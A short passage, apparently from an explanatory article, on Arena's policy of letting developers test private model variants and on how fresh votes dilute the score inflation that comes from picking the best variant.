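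Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, keeps these rules and still allows multiple private variants. Arena shares the variants' results only with the developer, who may withdraw a variant before its test is complete.

Fresh votes reduce the luck in the variant's score because they didn't affect which variant was chosen. If Arena combines 3,000 private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, three fifths of the original excess remains, or about 7 of its estimated 11 points. After 27,000 fresh votes, about 1 point would remain. A rating based only on fresh votes would have none of this excess, although it would be noisier at first. A benchmark with fixed tasks has no fresh votes to add, so removing the luck from a privately selected score requires new tasks.
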